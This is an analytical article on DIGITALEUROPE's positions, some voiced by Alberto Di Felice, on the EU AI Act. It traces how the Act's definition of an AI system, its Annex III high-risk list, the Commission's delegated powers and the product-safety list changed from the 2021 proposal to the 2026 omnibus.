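# Alberto Di Felice and DIGITALEUROPE on the AI Act's definition of AI and its high-risk list

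## The 2021 proposal and the people who spoke for DIGITALEUROPE

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for the technology industry, lobbied on the text from the first day, and Alberto Di Felice was one of the people who spoke for it. The association supported the law's aims but argued over how much software the law would count as AI, which uses it would classify as high-risk, and whether a company could show that its own system should not be classified that way.

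The answers determined who would bear the cost of the law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) had four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It would ban unacceptable practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Limited-risk systems would have to meet transparency rules, for instance by telling people that they were dealing with a machine, and minimal-risk systems would face only voluntary codes of conduct. Almost all the compliance work would be for high-risk systems.

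A software company therefore had to find out whether its program was an "AI system", which in 2021 meant software built with one of the programming techniques listed in an annex. If it was, the company had to check whether the system was also high-risk. A wide definition combined with loosely worded high-risk lists could have put fairly ordinary business software under the same rules as a hospital diagnostic tool.

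### Two routes into the high-risk class

One route to high-risk status was through product-safety law. The European Commission attached to its proposal a list of EU laws on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods (the product list). An AI system was high-risk if it was a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law required an outside body to assess the product before sale. The assessment requirement narrowed this route considerably, because manufacturers may certify many of these goods themselves. But the term "safety component" was broad, covering parts with a safety function and any part whose failure would endanger people or property.

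Under the Commission's proposal, almost none of the AI Act would apply directly to AI in cars, aircraft, trains and ships. Instead, the Commission would have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it wrote technical rules under each sector's own laws.

The other route depended on the system's intended use. Annex III listed sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and an AI system intended for one of them was high-risk whatever product it was part of. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents determined the intended use. The 2021 text set no further test, so a program for sorting job applications was high-risk even if a recruiter went on to read every application.

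The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, had the heaviest obligations. It had to manage risks over the system's whole life, train it on data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people could oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider had to complete a conformity assessment (a check against these requirements) and affix the CE mark. After the sale, it had to monitor the system continuously and report serious incidents within 15 days.

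A company that broke the data rules could be fined up to €30 million or 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For most other breaches the maximum was €20 million or 4 per cent. The organisation that used the system, which the Commission called the "user" and the adopted law calls the "deployer", had lighter duties. It had to follow the instructions, monitor how the system performed and report problems. But a user took on the provider's duties if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed its purpose or substantially modified it.

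Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file, thought 80 to 90 per cent of AI activity would stay outside the regulation, according to Bracy's November 2022 report, *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations*. DIGITALEUROPE's position paper *AI Act trilogues* (2023) cites a similar figure from the Commission's impact assessment, which assumed that one in ten AI systems sold in the EU would be high-risk. The two figures are consistent, but one is a politician's estimate and the other an assumption. An average is also of little use to a company whose products are all in one listed sector, and DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that the vast majority of products in medical technology would be high-risk.

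### From proposal to law

The European Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* places the proposal under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, have equal standing. Each works out its own version of the Commission's text. The Council's agreed version is its general approach. Negotiators for both institutions then meet the Commission in trilogues, closed talks that aim at a single text, and the Parliament and the Council must each approve the result. For the AI Act the main dates were these:

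- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- December 2022: the Council adopts its general approach.
- June 2023: the Parliament adopts its position.
- December 2023: the trilogue negotiators reach a political deal.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.

The Parliament took longer than its own staff had expected. Its members tabled more than 3,300 amendments, a few hundred more than for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German member Axel Voss, told Bracy in November 2022 that he expected a plenary vote by the end of March and trilogues from April. But the two lead committees did not vote until 11 May, the date of DIGITALEUROPE's *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023). Zenner had wanted a deal by the end of 2023, ahead of the European election the next spring, and the negotiators reached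 one with a few weeks to spare.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), dated 23 November, named two remaining sticking points: the treatment of general-purpose AI and its underlying models, and the risk of a poor fit with existing sector laws. Neither the definition of AI nor the test for Annex III systems was among them. Industry probably regarded both as close to settled, or at least as less urgent than the sudden arrival of ChatGPT in the negotiations. According to Vangelista's *Introduction to the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the adopted Act was to apply in full from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions, two years after it entered into force. The Commission had proposed the same two-year gap in 2021.

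The Commission also asked for the power to adopt delegated acts, which would let it amend parts of the law, including the technique list and Annex III, without the full legislative procedure. Under the 2021 text, it would send each delegated act to the Parliament and the Council simultaneously. The act would take effect unless one of them objected within three months, a period either could extend by another three. An ordinary amendment, by contrast, needs the agreement of both institutions. Either institution could also withdraw the power at any time, although acts already in force would stand. A company could thus find its product in the high-risk class without any new legislation, so the industry cared about the conditions on this power as well as the lists themselves.

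### DIGITALEUROPE and its first reaction

In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE put its membership at more than 45,000 businesses, with 105 large corporations as direct members and 41 national trade associations, such as Germany's bitkom and France's numeum. The corporate members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta; the medical product makers Siemens Healthineers, Philips and Roche; the banks ING, Santander and CaixaBank; and Workday, which sells personnel software. The law was likely to apply to the medical companies through its product list and to the banks and Workday through Annex III. This mix of members helps to explain why the association contested so many parts of the law and why its papers contain so many pages on medical devices.

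DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission in the years before the proposal. Her article *Seven questions to ask when looking at the EU's new AI regulation* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2021), dated 20 April 2021, the day before the Commission published the proposal, lists "What is high risk?" first. She expected a risk-based law and supported that approach because it would avoid duplicating the protections in sector legislation, but she thought it made a precise definition of high risk more important. She also asked whether software would have to go through conformity assessments designed for physical goods, and wrote that a company cannot wait weeks for approval to patch a security flaw.

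She responded the next day in DIGITALEUROPE's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021), welcoming the risk-based approach "as recommended by the High-Level Expert Group" and calling the proposal "a good baseline". She had been a member of that group, so her support for the approach conceded little. Almost everyone agreed on the principle but disagreed about where to draw the lines. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), from the European Internet Forum (EIF), a Brussels discussion platform, summarises a January 2022 debate in which the speaker from the consumer organisation BEUC also accepted a risk-based law but asked for more ambition and clarity on the banned practices.

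Bonefeld-Dahl's main doubt in April 2021 was about the product compliance system. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) developed the point that August in its initial findings on the proposal. In EU product law, legislators set essential requirements, and standards bodies turn these into technical standards with industry's participation. A company that builds to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, and outside assessment is the exception. DIGITALEUROPE doubted that this system would work for AI. It argued that engineers can usually measure whether a product is physically safe, but that risks to fundamental rights are more subjective and depend on the particular use, so the provider will often be unable to judge them. It also saw little sense in a CE mark for software, and it expected the costs to recur because each substantial modification would require a new assessment.

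The argument about rights is the better one. A standard can set the load a cable must bear, but it is much less clear what number it would set for fair treatment in hiring. The Commission's text on updates was milder than Bonefeld-Dahl had feared. A change counted as a substantial modification only if it affected the system's compliance with the requirements or altered its intended purpose, which a routine security patch would not normally do.

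### What carries Di Felice's name

Di Felice's name does not appear in any of these 2021 texts. The contacts listed in the August paper are two of his colleagues, Julien Chasserieau and Lara Visser. In April, Bonefeld-Dahl spoke publicly for DIGITALEUROPE.

According to EIF's *Speaker profile*, Di Felice holds degrees in law and European studies and spent seven years at Qualcomm, the American mobile technology company, where he worked on EU policy for privacy, telecoms and connected cars, among other subjects. He joined DIGITALEUROPE in February 2018 and headed its work on AI, cybersecurity, data and privacy, telecoms and consumer policy. He then became its Policy and Legal Counsel, responsible for the quality of everything the policy teams produce. The profile is undated, so it doesn't show when he changed posts. The October 2023 position paper lists him as Director for Infrastructure, Privacy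 and Security Policy, but the web page for DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) gives his newer title. That page also gives more senior titles for both colleagues listed with him, so the association probably updated it later, and he most likely changed posts after the paper came out.

Di Felice holds the European privacy certificate of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The IAPP's *Alberto Di Felice, CIPP/E* lists him as a speaker on "The AI Act: The State of The Art" at its European congress in 2022 and on "Then and Now: The Progression of the AI Act" a year later. On 30 November 2023, about a week before the political deal on the Act, he spoke at an IAPP meeting in Brussels that compared AI regulation in the EU, the UK, the US and China. The list suggests that he spoke regularly on the subject, but it gives only the session titles, not what he argued.

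Di Felice's own words come from Bracy's report, which appeared on the IAPP's site a few weeks before the Council adopted its general approach. He objected that the Commission had merged product safety with fundamental rights. His example was lifts, which he said the proposal treated as high-risk although they pose no high risk to anyone's fundamental rights. (Strictly, the proposal covered AI in a lift's safety components, not lifts as such.) "There are no standards available anywhere," he told Bracy, and he predicted "zero harmonized standards" at the end of the two years companies would have to comply once the law was in force. He also thought the negotiators had rather neglected regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision, and he wanted more protection from liability for companies that took part. His request to regulators was "at least be kind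 to me," because, he argued, a company takes a risk by opening itself to them in this way.

Di Felice's phrasing is livelier than anything in the position papers, but DIGITALEUROPE had already taken the same positions. In its August 2021 paper, it had drawn the same contrast between product safety and fundamental rights, and had asked for a longer transition so that standards could be ready. Bonefeld-Dahl had called for limited liability in sandboxes in her April 2021 blog post. DIGITALEUROPE repeated these demands in October 2023, asking for a transition of at least 48 months and no penalties for sandbox participants who keep to the plan agreed with the authorities. Di Felice was speaking as its representative, and nothing in Bracy's report shows him departing from its positions.

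The October 2023 paper is the only DIGITALEUROPE position on the AI Act that can be linked to Di Felice by name, and it lists him only as the last of three contacts, after Chasserieau and Bianca Manelli. A contact may not have written the paper, so its arguments are attributed here to the association. Bracy does not quote him on the definition of AI either, although it was one of the Parliament's main disputes that autumn. The industry's case on the definition comes from DIGITALEUROPE's papers, beginning with the one from August 2021.

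## What counts as an AI system

Under Article 3(1) of the 2021 proposal, software was an AI system if it used a method from the technique list and could generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people had set. The output condition excluded very little, since almost any business program produces some output for a purpose that somebody chose. Whether software counted as AI therefore depended almost entirely on the technique list.

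### The technique list

The European Commission put three groups of methods on the list:

- Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following steps that a programmer wrote out. The Commission named supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and deep learning.
- Logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which a program draws conclusions from encoded facts and rules. Expert systems are the classic example.
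- Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising an estimate as data come in), and search and optimisation methods.

The statistical group drew the most obvious objection because it set no minimum level of complexity. Fitting a trend line to last year's sales is a statistical approach, and so is taking an average. Optimisation includes finding the shortest delivery route. The Commission had captured "about every technique currently known", according to Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* (2021).

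DIGITALEUROPE called the definition "too wide" in August 2021. It argued that the list included many applications that raised no major concerns about data, opaqueness, safety or reliability, and that treating such "basic" algorithms as AI would dramatically increase the law's scope. Companies would then have to check whether the law covered software not conventionally called AI. The association quoted both logic-based and statistical methods, so its objection extended beyond the statistical ones.

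The Danish government agreed. In comments on the Artificial Intelligence Act circulated by the Council that November, it complained that the definition covered "common statistical systems" that had existed for decades. It wanted to add that an AI system "operates with a level of autonomy", and to state separately that software applying codified rules was not AI. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a paper from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Barczentewicz and Mueller likewise argued that such a broad definition would regulate a wide range of software at significant cost.

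Instead of Denmark's remedy, DIGITALEUROPE suggested that the definition could cover only techniques that might pose a high risk "due to their evolving nature or other aspects of their functioning". This would have made risk part of the definition, although the proposal already dealt with risk at the next step, mostly by looking at use. The risk of a regression formula depends on whether it predicts ice-cream sales or decides who gets a mortgage, so nobody could list risky techniques without asking what people would use them for. In the same paper, DIGITALEUROPE praised the focus on a system's actual purpose. If "evolving nature" meant systems that go on learning after release, the definition might also have missed a recruitment model trained once and then frozen.

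The complaint about uncertainty had more force for some companies than for others. A firm whose software booked meeting rooms could see from Annex III that this use wasn't listed, and rule out high-risk duties whether or not the software counted as AI. The definition mattered for simple software with a sensitive use, such as a fixed formula for ranking job applicants. It also mattered for products, because it was one of the few things that could keep a medical device's software out of the high-risk class.

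### The case for a broad definition

In *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), Joanna Bryson argues that simple software should not escape regulation if it has a sensitive use. Bryson is professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, and her chapter appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues. She recounts a telephone call with a German official responsible for digital policy, who insisted that machine learning is different from regular computer science. She agreed but thought the difference was irrelevant. She argues that a lender, even one that built its system out of "clockwork and hamsters", should give anyone it refuses a loan enough explanation to be sure that it respected their rights.

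Bryson adds that a company using a simple method should easily be able to defend itself in court. That doesn't fully answer the industry's objection, because providers of high-risk systems have to document and assess them before anyone complains. But simple software should be cheaper to document, and her main point about the loan applicant doesn't depend on the outcome in court. According to Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she also warned in a 2022 essay against making the definition too broad. Her own later summary of that essay is that legislators should "just make the definition general".

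Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name?*, published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, made the fullest case for a broad definition. They argued that rule-based programs create risks comparable to those of machine learning, and cited racial and gender bias in software going back to the 1970s. They also argued that a neural network is no more opaque than a linear regression to the person affected if nobody explains either. They expected a narrow definition to distort engineering choices, because developers might pick a less accurate method, or train a model and then translate it into step-by-step code, to stay outside the law. Many products combine machine learning with expert systems, so under a narrow definition a company would have to work out which part the law covered.

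Renda and Engler replied to the concern about over-regulation that most AI systems would not be high-risk and so would face no requirements. They counted the list of techniques as another filter, which is hard to accept given how much was on it. They proposed a broad definition followed by a second stage, in which a new AI Office and sector regulators would identify the techniques and applications that were risky in a particular context. Like DIGITALEUROPE, they wanted risky techniques singled out, but only once the use was known. This avoids the main flaw in the association's remedy, though companies would have had to wait for the regulators' decisions to learn whether the requirements applied to them.

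In the Parliament, supporters of broad and narrow definitions both appealed to legal certainty. Caterina Rodelli of the digital rights group Access Now told Bracy in November 2022 that a narrow definition "is problematic and would lead to legal uncertainty". Her organisation feared a "paper tiger" that left out too many harmful uses. Kai Zenner insisted on a narrow definition because a broad one would increase the overlap with data protection and other existing laws. Dragoș Tudorache did not want to regulate virtually all software and said a good majority in the Parliament agreed.

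At the European Internet Forum debate of January 2022, Brando Benifei and Emilia Tantar called for clearer definitions. Benifei shared responsibility for the AI Act file with Tudorache, and Tantar was from DIGITAL SME, a separate association for smaller companies. Di Felice did not speak at the debate.

### How the wording changed

The governments in the Council of the EU dropped the technique list, along with the Commission's power to amend it. Their general approach, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), limited AI to systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches to "infer" how to achieve the objectives people give them. The governments wanted to separate AI from "more classical software systems". The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, also excluded systems that run on rules "defined solely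 by natural persons", much as Denmark had asked.

This narrowed the definition less than it seems to. The statistical group disappeared as a separate category, but the Council's recital on machine learning gave logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as examples. Most of the methods DIGITALEUROPE had called basic in 2021 were therefore still listed, now under machine learning. But a program now had to infer something, and using a listed method was no longer enough.

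The exclusion for human-written rules also addresses part of Renda and Engler's worry about evasion. If a developer trains a model and exports it as a long series of if-then statements, those rules were not defined solely by people, so on a fair reading the exclusion would not apply.

The Parliament's June 2023 definition, by contrast, named no techniques and did not require inference. As quoted in bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence*, it covered any "machine-based system" designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that could generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. The Parliament modelled it on the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, according to National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*.

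Spain, which chaired the Council's work in the second half of 2023, thought the Parliament's definition was too broad, and other governments shared the concern. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), writing for a digital rights organisation in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, reported in July that governments increasingly wanted to postpone the question until September and wait for the OECD to review its own definition. They considered both the Parliament's and the Council's wordings vague enough to leave dangerous loopholes.

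In October, DIGITALEUROPE advised the negotiators to combine the Parliament's and the Council's definitions. It wanted the result to follow the OECD and NIST, the American standards institute, so that companies could sell in other countries under similar rules. It considered the Parliament's wording closer to international practice, and the Council's better at distinguishing AI from "merely advanced software systems", citing the Council's explicit reference to autonomy and system-generated outputs. But the Parliament's text referred to both as well. The important difference was inference, which DIGITALEUROPE did not mention.

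The OECD published its revised definition in November 2023, and the adopted Act follows it closely. The full adopted wording, which the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025) reproduces, keeps the Parliament's frame and adds the Council's requirement of inference:

| Element | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
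| Autonomy | No reference | "Elements of autonomy" | "Varying levels of autonomy" | "Varying levels of autonomy" |
| Inference | No requirement | Required | No requirement | Required |
| Adaptiveness after release | No reference | No reference | No reference | Optional: a system "may exhibit" it |
| Named techniques | Three groups, in an annex | Two groups, in the article | None | None in the article; two groups in a recital |
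| Objectives | Set by people | Set by people | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |

The autonomy requirement probably excludes little software in any of these versions. During drafting, the Council of the EU replaced "a certain level" of autonomy with "elements" of autonomy to make the text clearer and more precise, but neither phrase sets a minimum. Adaptiveness is optional and excludes nothing, so a model that stops learning before its release can still be an AI system. That would have been doubtful under DIGITALEUROPE's 2021 remedy. Inference therefore has to separate AI from ordinary software.

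The outcome is very close to what DIGITALEUROPE recommended in October 2023. That is weak evidence of its influence, though, because governments were already inclined to wait for the OECD three months before DIGITALEUROPE published its paper.

### A loan forecast under the four texts

Suppose a bank wants to estimate how likely loan applicants are to default. An analyst could use a spreadsheet that averages past default rates for each income band, or the bank could train a neural network on the same records. Both methods give the loan officer a percentage for credit scoring, a purpose listed in Annex III.

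Under the Commission's 2021 text both tools were AI systems. The network used machine learning, and the averages were a statistical approach.

The Council's text clearly covered the network. It probably did not cover the table of averages, since the analyst chose the bands and the calculation, and the spreadsheet did not work out how to reach its objective. If the analyst had replaced the averages with a logistic regression, a standard formula fitted to past cases to give a probability, the same spreadsheet would probably have counted as an AI system. The Council described learning as optimising a model's parameters from data, and fitting a regression does that.

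Both tools probably came under the Parliament's wording, as both are machine-based and produce predictions. The bank's best argument would have been that a spreadsheet has no autonomy at all, because it does nothing until somebody opens it. That argument might well have failed, because the wording referred to "varying levels" of autonomy and set no minimum.

The adopted Act covers the network, but whether it covers the spreadsheet depends on what "infers" means. A recital describes the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, and keeps the Council's exclusion for rules defined solely by people. This suggests that the Act excludes the table of averages, but doesn't settle whether it covers the regression.

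### The Commission's guidelines of February 2025

The Commission issued guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025, according to *Defining AI under the EU AI Act* by Wantz, Baskaya and colleagues. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects them to "evolve over time". The Law Society of Ireland points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements and apply them across a system's life, from building to use. An element may be present in only one of these two phases. This matters for a developer who trains a model and ships it as fixed code, because the inference can take place during building.

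They also describe four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

- systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or displaying sales figures on a dashboard;
- programs based on classical heuristics (rules of thumb), such as a traditional chess program;
- simple prediction systems, for instance one that forecasts a shop's daily sales from the past average.

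The bank's table of averages most resembles the last of these, so it would probably not be an AI system. The Act's high-risk protections would then cover an applicant turned down because of the neural network but not one turned down because of the table. Bryson's objection applies to this result. Whether the logistic regression is an AI system remains doubtful. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in their passage on optimisation, but that passage may not cover a regression that scores people.

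The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, called the definition opaque and thought the guidelines made it even less clear. The European Law Institute had proposed its own three-factor test. Its vice-president, the senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, warned at the *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025), less than two weeks after the guidelines appeared, that ambiguity could have unintended legal and practical consequences.

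A reaction from DIGITALEUROPE to the final guidelines is hard to find. The exclusions address much of its 2021 complaint that the law would treat basic algorithms as AI. It also complained that companies would have to check whether the law covered their conventional software, and a bank with a regression in a spreadsheet still has to check.

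## Which uses are listed as high-risk, and who may change the list

Once a bank finds that its credit tool is an AI system, it has to check Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and training, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*, by the app developers' trade association ACT, explains that the annex lists specific uses within each area. Only these uses can make a system high-risk. Credit scoring is listed under essential services, but a bank's software for planning its advertising doesn't match any entry.

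DIGITALEUROPE supported a detailed list in August 2021 because a list gave companies legal certainty. But DIGITALEUROPE wanted the entries to be "more concrete and thoroughly defined", so that they would not cover trivial or ancillary uses of AI.

### Office software at the waterworks

The association's example was the phrase "management and operation of critical infrastructure", which it thought could include AI-supported office management. But that phrase was only the heading, and the Commission's entry under it covered safety components used in running road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A water company runs critical infrastructure, but an AI system it uses to book meeting rooms has no safety function and endangers nobody if it fails, so it would not have been high-risk under the 2021 text either.

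Software that schedules control-room shifts would have been a better example. It is an office tool, but a mistake in it could leave nobody watching the water pressure. The 2021 definition of a safety component included any part whose failure would endanger people or property. DIGITALEUROPE was right that the wording was loose, but the problem was in that definition, not the heading.

The adopted entry adds critical digital infrastructure, but a recital narrows the entry by describing safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, and are not needed for the infrastructure to function. The recital's examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Shift-planning software probably falls outside this description.

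The AI omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, settled the easier cases. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, convenience, automation or service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This rule applies throughout the Act, including the infrastructure entry, so the meeting-room software is now clearly outside that entry.

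The Commission has also drafted guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Donawa, a medical-device consultancy, quotes the Commission's announcement that these examples "are not to be considered as exhaustive". They are still the closest match to the concrete use cases that DIGITALEUROPE requested in 2021.

### Elections and recommender systems

The Parliament's June 2023 position added to the high-risk list systems for influencing elections, and the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to choose what to show people. In October, DIGITALEUROPE objected that both entries would duplicate the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which already required platforms to manage such risks.

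This argument was good for recommender systems, since the Parliament's entry applied only to platforms that the Digital Services Act already singled out. It was weaker for elections, because a company that sells voter-targeting software to a political party need not be a platform. The negotiators dropped the recommender entry and kept the elections entry, with an exception for tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for campaign logistics.

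DIGITALEUROPE agreed with part of the list. In the same paper, it called credit scoring high-risk and fraud scoring lower-risk. The credit entry in the adopted Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

### The Commission's power to amend

The 2021 proposal let the Commission extend the law by delegated act in two ways. Under Article 4 it could update the list of techniques, provided that new ones resembled those already on it. Under Article 7 it could add a use to Annex III if the use belonged to one of the annex's eight areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights was at least as great, in severity and probability, as that of uses already listed.

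To judge that risk, the Commission had to consider, among other things, how widely the system was used, whether it had already caused harm, whether the people affected could opt out, and whether the harm was reversible. It could have added a new kind of hiring software this way, but not a chatbot that gives diet advice, however dangerous, because diet advice is in none of the eight areas.

In 2021 DIGITALEUROPE asked for robust evidence for each addition to the list, early involvement of stakeholders and a suitably long transition. Two years later it opposed the Parliament's plan to let risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law count as well, arguing that these aims were commendable but hard to enforce technically. This objection isn't very convincing for the environment, since a data centre's electricity use is easier to measure than fairness in hiring, but it has more force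 for the rule of law.

Others wanted the list to be easy to change. At the January 2022 debate held by EIF, Yordanka Ivanova of the Commission said the law should stay flexible because the technology was developing fast, and Andrea Renda warned against a text that would be obsolete by the time it reached the market. Michelakaki, in *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay*, summarises a closed roundtable that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) and the Ada Lovelace Institute held in Brussels in November 2022. Some speakers, whom she does not name, preferred general principles and a risk assessment to any fixed list. Defenders of the list replied that self-assessment would favour large companies, which have the lawyers and the financial incentive to take a less cautious approach.

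Some of these defenders wanted the list to be easy to update because risky new uses kept appearing. One expert objected to leaving the updates to the Commission, arguing that it has political motives, and proposed a bottom-up process involving regulators and the public.

DIGITALEUROPE's own figures support the case for delegated acts. According to its *AI omnibus* (2026), an ordinary EU law took about 20 months on average in the 2019–2024 term, and the AI Act took 39. A harmful use could spread widely in that time. The objection about politics is harder to dismiss, but the Parliament and the Council are political bodies too, and either can block a delegated act.

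The adopted Act leaves the power with the Commission and lets it shorten the list as well:

| Power of the Commission | 2021 proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Change the technique list | Yes | No; the list is gone |
| Add uses to Annex III | Yes, within the eight areas | Yes, within the eight areas |
| Modify uses in Annex III | No | Yes |
| Remove uses from Annex III | No | Yes |
| Duration of the power | Unlimited | Five years from August 2024, then renewed unless Parliament or Council objects |

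In their 2022 general approach, the governments in the Council asked for the power to remove uses from the list. The Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. A use may therefore stay on the list even if its risk has fallen well below the level that would justify adding it today.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law excluded from the grounds for adding uses to the high-risk list, and the adopted Article 7 excludes them. It was less successful on procedure. Article 7 gives the Commission more criteria to consider than the 2021 proposal did, including the benefits of a system, but it sets no particular standard of proof and guarantees no minimum transition period. The AI omnibus changed neither Article 7 nor Annex III.

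### Di Felice's lift

Neither of these powers applies to the product list, which is the other way a system can be classed as high-risk. Di Felice was referring to this list when he complained to Bracy that lifts do not threaten fundamental rights.

EU law requires outside assessment for lifts, so the proposal classed an AI system in a lift as high-risk if it was a safety component. A system that detects a person standing in a closing door would qualify, but one that chooses which lift answers a call, to shorten the wait, normally would not.

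Under the product route, a risk to health and safety is enough, even without a risk to fundamental rights, and a door that closes on someone poses such a risk. Di Felice can still object that both routes lead to the same duties, so the maker of a door sensor has to meet requirements written partly with hiring and credit in mind. But this is less absurd than it sounds, because one of those duties is to check training data for bias, and a sensor trained mostly on standing adults may well miss a child or a wheelchair user.

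Kai Zenner gave Bracy the more troubling example of eye surgery that AI guides more precisely than any doctor could, where he argued that human oversight might injure the patient. The proposal required that people be able to oversee and stop the system, not that a surgeon correct each movement. Still, the example shows that a general safeguard can be awkward in a specialised product.

### The campaign on the product list

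After the Act was adopted, DIGITALEUROPE campaigned on this complaint. The product list has two sections. For goods in Section A, which in 2024 included machinery, medical devices, toys, radio equipment and lifts, the high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the sector's own law. For goods in Section B, which includes cars, aircraft and marine equipment, the duties apply only once the Commission has written them into the sector's rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (June 2025) called for the whole list to follow the Section B model.

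DIGITALEUROPE lists Di Felice as a contact on this paper and two from 2026, as well as on the October 2023 paper. The arguments are again the association's.

DIGITALEUROPE's main practical argument concerned the bodies that assess products. A manufacturer needs a body authorised under both the sector law and the AI Act, but only about 20 of the 44 bodies for medical devices planned to apply for authorisation under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE also said that the laws use conflicting concepts of risk. The AI Act requires a company to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, while medical-device law allows some risk in return for a clinical benefit.

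The Commission partly agreed, and in December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices to Section B. On 26 March 2026, the Parliament voted to move everything in Section A to Section B.

In its *Q&A* (2026), published two weeks later, DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of the double system at €31 billion over five years and relates this to Europe's 2.2 million manufacturers. It expects a 50-person firm that builds in an AI safety component to pay almost €600,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards, and attributes the figures to the Commission's methodology.

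Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts the initial cost at €320,000 to €600,000. She credits the lower figure to the Commission's 2021 study, while the upper one comes from the German AI Association. She breaks the upper figure down into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, so half of this "initial" cost seems to recur every year.

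At €1.2 million per firm over five years, the €31 billion total would pay for about 26,000 firms, or little more than 1 per cent of the 2.2 million. The total comes to €6.2 billion a year, but Bonefeld-Dahl's article cites a DIGITALEUROPE estimate of €3.3 billion a year for complying with the entire AI Act. The estimates may have different bases, but she does not reconcile them. The €31 billion is also a cost, not the amount the merger would save. DIGITALEUROPE insists that every high-risk requirement would remain after the merger, so a good part of the cost would too.

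Bonefeld-Dahl's one example is more persuasive than the totals. Animals kept triggering the safety light barriers at a factory and stopping production at night. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but gave up on it after looking at the AI Act's requirements.

### The critics' case

DIGITALEUROPE wrote the Q&A to answer its opponents, whose arguments it describes at some length. TÜV AI.Lab, from the testing industry, had found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contained no AI-specific requirements, so moving the products would in effect exempt them. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, predicted a gap of five to ten years. The German trade union confederation feared for people who work beside robots. On 7 April, 32 organisations, including BEUC and associations of European doctors and hospitals, warned of a gap in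 consumer and patient protection.

DIGITALEUROPE replied that the 11 laws showed the situation before the merger, after which the Commission would add the missing requirements by delegated act. It expected little extra delay, since standards and assessment bodies were late anyway. It also said that certification companies earn money from mandatory assessments. That is true, but manufacturers have an equally clear interest in avoiding them.

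DIGITALEUROPE's favourite precedent, the regulation of AI in cars, is doubtful because the approach had barely been tested by July 2026. The association wrote that nobody argues AI in cars is regulated inconsistently with the rest of the Act, but the European Union was then still expecting the Section B laws, which include those on cars, to take in the AI requirements "in due course". The critics were right that the Act imposes no AI-specific duties on Section B products until the Commission acts, and a firm deadline is the obvious remedy.

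### What the AI omnibus changed

The negotiators adopted that remedy for one sector. They moved machinery to Section B and ordered the Commission to put equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices, radio equipment, toys and lifts stayed in Section A, but with concessions:

- By August 2027 the Commission must specify, in delegated acts, which AI Act duties it can limit because a sector's law protects people at least as well.
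- A part has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Parts whose failure would endanger people or property still count.
- An outside assessment that a product needs solely for other reasons, such as radio interference, no longer helps to make its AI high-risk.
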